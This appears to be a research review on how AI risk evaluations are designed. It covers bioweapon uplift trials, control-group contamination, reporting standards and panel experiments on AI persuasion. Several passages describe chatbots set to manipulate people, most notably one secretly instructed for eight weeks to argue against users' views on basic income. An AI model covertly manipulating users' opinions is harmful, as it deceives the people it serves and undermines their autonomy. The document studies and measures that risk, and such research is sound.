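Active Site went further than most to prevent contamination. It gave participants restricted laptops and phones, blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, and put the two groups in separate rooms. The control group could read online forums but not post on them, and Active Site blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask for help. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI, in no more than a quarter of the sessions. Excluding them did not change any conclusions.

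Some people may not have admitted using AI at home, since self-reports often miss covert use. But such contamination can't explain the main result, because it pulls a positive effect towards zero and doesn't make the AI group do worse. If four of the 76 people in the control group had used AI throughout, and everyone in the AI group had too, a true uplift of 20 points would still have appeared as about 19. If a third of the control group had secretly used it, the uplift would have appeared as about 13.

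Scale AI and SecureBio had weaker controls. They told people to use the version of Google's results without AI summaries, and logged every request to the models on the study's own platform. The researchers acknowledge that these logs can't show whether someone opened ChatGPT on a phone. Such contamination is less of a concern here because the measured uplift was already so large, and contamination would mean the true effect was even larger.

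At Los Alamos, staff watched participants in the laboratory and kept them apart. This is probably the most reliable method for ten people over a few days, but it would be expensive for 153 people over eight weeks.

One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed compared uplift studies with drug trials. Patients who don't receive a new drug in a trial usually can't get it elsewhere, but anyone in an uplift study's control group can find a chatbot in seconds. Other interviewees suggested monitoring participants, separating the groups, and offering an amnesty at the end so that people could admit using a chatbot against the rules without losing pay. An amnesty is simple to offer and gives researchers the figure they need to correct for rule-breaking, though only if people answer honestly.

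Deciding which tools a control group should have is also becoming harder, because search engines now include AI and older models are freely available. A developer should give the control group no AI if it wants to measure how much risk all AI adds, but should allow existing models if it wants to measure how much a new model adds to them. The second comparison will usually show less uplift, and a reader who confuses the two could mistake a small improvement on an already dangerous model for evidence of safety.

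### Are novices the wrong people to test?

Some critics of novice trials argue that trained people are a more realistic danger than novices because they can ask better questions, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the work. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained scientists among its members. If a model helps experts before it helps beginners, a developer that tests only beginners will notice the danger late.

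The main reply is that novices far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose one adult in a million would try to cause mass deaths if they had the means. That would be 200 people among 200 million adults, but only 0.1 among 100,000 trained biologists. The novices would pose the greater risk unless a trained attacker was more than 2,000 times as likely to succeed. That is quite possible if a novice's chance of success is close to zero, so the argument depends on that chance, which novice trials try to measure.

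Experts may also have less to gain because they can already do much of the work. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, however, the experts' scores rose more than the students', although the difference could be due to chance.

Researchers also disagree about how much protection a novice's lack of laboratory experience provides. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals against relying on it because the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. Active Site's low success rates suggest that even basic skills are hard to learn alone in the eight weeks its participants had, but an attacker could take longer.

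*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of one of Anthropic's assessments, explains that the company already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known weapons. Anthropic now focuses on whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. Another trial with undergraduates would be of little use for that purpose.

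Anthropic ran two trials of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, one on writing a virology protocol and the other on planning a biological catastrophe. The participants were biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's report. In the virology trial, participants with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. In the planning trial, nobody produced a plan that graders considered both highly uplifted by the model and credible to carry out.

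It is hard to compare models through the people who use them. *Section 2* of the same summary reports that participants averaged 4.3 critical failures in their virology protocols with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful than its predecessor, but a slightly weaker group of biologists could have produced the same pattern. The low figure for Mythos Preview could also partly reflect who took part.

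| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists and 50 students | Written answers | Small gains, not statistically significant |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 laboratory employees new to biology | Laboratory work | 3 of 5 succeeded with AI, 1 of 5 without, on the first attempt |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | Laboratory work | 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without |
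| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, some practised with models | Problems on a computer | About 17% accuracy with AI, 5% without |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with little or no training | Written plans | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Biologists with PhD-level training | Virology protocol | Average score 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without |

The trials that used written tasks could not test whether someone would succeed in a laboratory, and the two laboratory trials did not include experts. A lack of practical skills held back Active Site's novices. Experts have those skills, so AI's advice might help them more in a laboratory.

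Such a trial would be difficult. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and employs one of the Active Site trial's senior authors, notes that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices. If they are working on something new, success is also harder to define and the research needs closer supervision. Experts also vary more than novices do. One way to account for this is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order.

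Time may be a bigger obstacle to large trials than cost. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with $2.9 million for one well-known set of biology test questions. But it took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while the trial itself was running. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use for each release. This schedule could work for a model whose safeguards the developer can tighten later, but not for one that anybody can download and keep.

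### What studies should report about their participants

Developers often publish too little for outsiders to judge these choices. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that companies' reports can leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice test or wrote a detailed plan. Of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed, three were not expected to be published at all because of commercial or security concerns.

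*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, developers should state which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active, and how they tried to get the best performance from it. If they compare the model with people, they should describe who the participants were, how they were recruited, how well they performed, and what was done to draw out that performance, which would cover matters such as pay, training and time limits. If people graded the answers, the report should describe the graders and how often they agreed.

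Under the standard, developers should also report what result would have changed their conclusion, and whether they wrote this down in advance. Otherwise, a company could describe almost any result as reassuring. If a detail might help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing that body's statement.

STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, not the quality of the test. Its first version is meant for benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for a model) and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, in an appendix. A developer could follow it fully without reporting how many people in a control group had used AI.

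*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for uplift studies, drawing on standards from medicine, psychology and other fields. Under these guidelines, researchers should state exactly which people, tasks and AI systems their conclusions apply to, and watch for contamination and for participants who don't use the AI they have been given. The guidelines also recommend a stricter threshold for new claims about cause and effect, a p-value of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05.

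Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms, but in safety research missing a real danger can be worse. Under the 0.005 rule, Active Site would have needed even more participants to establish a modest benefit. When a small trial falls short of the threshold, its report should therefore give the range of effects the trial could not rule out, as Active Site did, so that a developer does not treat "no significant uplift" as proof that the model gives no help.

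## Can online panels measure how persuasive AI is?

Researchers test persuasion on online panels more often than any other dangerous capability, because panel members can plausibly stand in for the audience an attacker would target. Uplift studies, by contrast, need participants who resemble the attacker, and such people are hard to recruit.

In the usual experiment, participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chat with a model instructed to change their minds, and then rate the policy again. A control group chats about something neutral, such as recycling. If the first group ends at an average of 62 and the control group at 50, the effect is 12 points. Because participants are randomly assigned to a conversation, the difference shows the persuasive conversation's effect on these people in this setting. It is much harder to estimate how the same model would affect voters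 who have no reason to talk to it.

### The largest experiments

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults through Prolific to discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The conversations moved people 9.4 points on average, and the team estimates that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move them 15.9. A chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, so a test that uses only single messages will understate how persuasive a chatbot can be.

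Some of the same researchers then compared AI with skilled people. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI moved Prolific participants about 13 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, and ordinary Prolific workers moved them 4.7. The debaters prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it only matched the debaters, who by then had practised against it.

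People can change a rating without committing to anything, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether they would sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation, which it defines as influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies with 10,101 crowdworkers in the UK, the US and India. Participants either talked with the model about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, or read about the topic on a set of cards. Afterwards they could give up part of their bonus, for example by donating it to a campaign group,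 not knowing that the researchers had invented it.

The cards were as one-sided as the chatbot, so these studies measure how much more persuasive a conversation is than reading biased text. This added effect was largest for investments and smallest for supplements, where the cards were unusually persuasive. In one supplement condition, the model strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did, though it could still have influenced people.

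Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, used a different benchmark, a three-minute video of a teacher. The video raised support for an immigration policy by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and a chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised it by 0.36. In a second experiment, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that the latest models were more persuasive than such advertisements.

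| Experiment | Participants | Comparison group | Immediate effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 models | 76,977 on Prolific | No persuasive chat | 9.4 points out of 100 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against experts | 4,055 on Prolific | Neutral chat | About 13 points out of 100 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | 14,779 on Prolific | Neutral chat | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more signatures |
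| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | 5,198 on Prolific | Unrelated video | 0.36 points on a five-point scale |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 crowdworkers in three countries | One-sided cards | Varied by subject |

### What payment changes

Political scientists separate persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. In a paid study, nearly all participants receive the message because they are paid to attend to it. The measured effect of a conversation can still be accurate, but any forecast that assumes the public would have the same conversation without being paid will be too high.

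In the experiments with 19 models, participants had to exchange only two rounds of messages to earn their fee but averaged seven, so they were not simply sitting out their time. However, they had already set aside time for a study, and nothing else was competing for it.

Paid participants may also guess what the researcher wants and go along with it, which psychologists call a demand effect. This would usually inflate the measured effect of persuasion, because a chatbot arguing for a policy reveals the hypothesis, while the control group's chat about recycling does not. Participants who resent being pushed would shrink it. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a 2019 test in which Mummolo and Peterson, working with more than 12,000 participants, found that telling people the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects. That is reassuring about survey experiments in general, but the test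 came before persuasive chatbots.

Real petitions gave participants a reason not to sign just to please the researcher, since signing meant agreeing to receive emails from the organisation. Donations are a weaker safeguard against this when people give away a bonus the researcher has only just offered them.

Many participants have done this kind of study before. The two petition experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, so roughly 3,200 people seem to have taken part in both, about a third of the second sample. In the attitude experiments that compared AI with experts, participants averaged four conversations each. This experience could raise or lower the measured effect. Participants who recognise the design may play along or argue back, and those whom a chatbot has already persuaded have less room to change their views. AI was still more persuasive than people in participants'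 first sessions.

Repeat participants distort results more when they are unevenly distributed between groups. Chen and colleagues point out that in a 2024 Anthropic test, repeat participants were much more common among people who read human-written arguments than among those who read AI-written ones. A difference between those groups could therefore come partly from who was in them.

Participants who answer through a language model could also make the measured effect too small or too large. Suppose people's ratings move 10 points, but 5% of participants hand the study to an AI agent. If the agents' ratings never change, the measured effect falls to 9.5 points. If the agents treat the persuader's claims as new evidence and their ratings move 40 points, it rises to 11.5. Rilla and colleagues warn that models may respond to experimental conditions in ways people don't, so researchers can't assume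 that AI answers only shrink an effect. But at the 1% rate of ChatGPT use found in Prolific workers' chat logs, even agents whose ratings moved 40 points would add only 0.3 points. The experiments that compared AI with experts also disabled copying and pasting. AI-written answers are therefore unlikely to explain effects of 10 points or more.

### How much remains weeks later?

Someone who agreed only to please the researcher has little reason to give the same answer in a new survey months later. A lasting effect is therefore good evidence that some people changed their minds.

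Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again one month after they talked to GPT-4o and found that 36–42% of the original effect remained. In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, 57% of the chatbot's effect and 56% of the video's remained after five weeks.

The longest follow-up came five to ten months after the conversations in which AI competed with experts. Among the 2,782 people who answered again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, participants could donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised far more than professional fundraisers. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

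These results show that panels measure more than politeness, and that a rating taken a minute after a conversation is a poor guide to an election several months away. They can't show how much of the immediate effect was genuine, because forgetting and the end of a demand effect would look the same.

### Eight weeks outside a survey

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the best test of AI persuasion in ordinary use, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot with web search and voice, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it fitted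 naturally into a conversation. The others used an unmodified version. At the end, some of this second group also had one openly persuasive chat about basic income inside a survey, as in a panel study.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that these effects would shift a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

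Lack of exposure explains only part of this tenfold gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people reached, which is still about a fifth of 0.36. Lack of exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two, leaving a factor of about five due to other causes.

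One likely reason is that the covert chatbot said little about basic income, a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open chat. Repeating its passing remarks did not help, since participants whose conversations had more openings for the subject heard about it more than twice as often but changed their views no more than the others.

Timing also affects the comparison, because researchers measured the open chat's effect immediately, when many of the covert messages were already weeks old. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how fast the open chat's effect faded, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. If the open effect had faded as GPT-4o's did in the 2025 experiments, about 0.13 to 0.15 would have remained after a month, still roughly four times the covert effect.

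Demand effects may account for some of the rest, since people could easily tell that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them. The experiment can't isolate demand effects, because the open and covert treatments also differed in length, timing and directness. The experiment is strong evidence that a panel result poorly predicts covert persuasion, but weaker evidence that the panel mismeasured the effect of the conversation itself.

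Even these voters had more exposure than ordinary users would. The researchers paid them $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered basic income, so the team added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. That raised the figure to 60%. But the secret instructions were deliberately mild, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive. Doing so would risk losing users, because people in the covert group already found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it.

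### Are panel members easier to persuade?

Before the field experiment, Velez and colleagues tested open conversations about basic income on 1,000 people from Prolific. One model shifted their views by 0.56 standard deviations and the other by 0.82, compared with 0.36 for the voters in the field experiment. Prolific participants may be easier to persuade, or more willing to say they have changed their minds. The difference could also arise because the voters had been answering a question about basic income every week, which may have settled their views.

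The voters weren't a random sample of the public either. Fewer than one in a thousand invitees enrolled. Democrats made up 52% of participants but 39% of registered voters in the three states. None of the experiments described here used a true probability sample, in which researchers select people at random and persuade most of them to take part. Reweighting a panel can't show how people who never join studies would respond to a chatbot.

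Results also differ by country. Akbulut and colleagues compared India with the UK and the US on 12 outcomes and found significant differences in 22 of the 24 comparisons. The tests pooled people across experimental conditions, so some of these differences may reflect how readily people in each country sign or donate, regardless of what they just read.

### Comparing models and forecasting influence

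A panel can still show which of two models is more persuasive if participants are randomly assigned to the models. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024. Both versions talked to the same kind of paid participant, so payment alone can't explain the difference.

Panels show which of two models is more persuasive more reliably than they show the size of the difference. Suppose that outside a survey one model would move people 6 points and another 4. If a demand effect adds 3 points to each, a panel will measure 9 and 7, so the stronger model will still rank first but will look 29% more persuasive instead of 50%. If paying participants makes them more attentive and this doubles both effects, the panel will measure 12 and 8, which preserves the order but doubles the gap.

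The models' ranking can change if paying participants helps one model more than the other. In the experiments comparing AI with experts, unrestricted AI averaged 294 words per message, and it lost its advantage when held to about 55. A model that persuades by supplying many facts benefits from readers who have agreed to stay. A model that makes one good point might do better when people are free to leave.

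The ranking also depends on what researchers measure. In the petition experiments, the conditions that most changed people's opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Telling the AI to provide facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies tested. A mixture of strategies raised it by 23.7. Eight strategies are too few to rule out a fairly strong link between opinions and actions, but a developer that tests only opinions could pick the wrong model as the more dangerous. Asking people how persuasive a message seems is an even worse measure, because their ratings rarely match how much the message changes minds. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on such ratings.

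A forecast of influence needs figures that a panel can't supply. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the effect on a population depends on how many people see a message as well as how far it moves each of them:

average effect on the population = share of people reached × effect on each person reached × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a campaign could get 2% of voters into a conversation like those in the experiments against experts. The immediate effect of 12.9 points would move average opinion by about 0.26 points, and the 1.9 points that remained months later would move it by about 0.04.

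Reaching people also costs money. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48–74, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with $100 by conventional methods, but that conventional methods were much easier to scale up. People who already use chatbots cost nothing extra to reach, but they seldom bring up elections. In late September 2026, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Those shares could rise, and when people ask a chatbot how to vote, the conversation is much closer to the kind that panels test.
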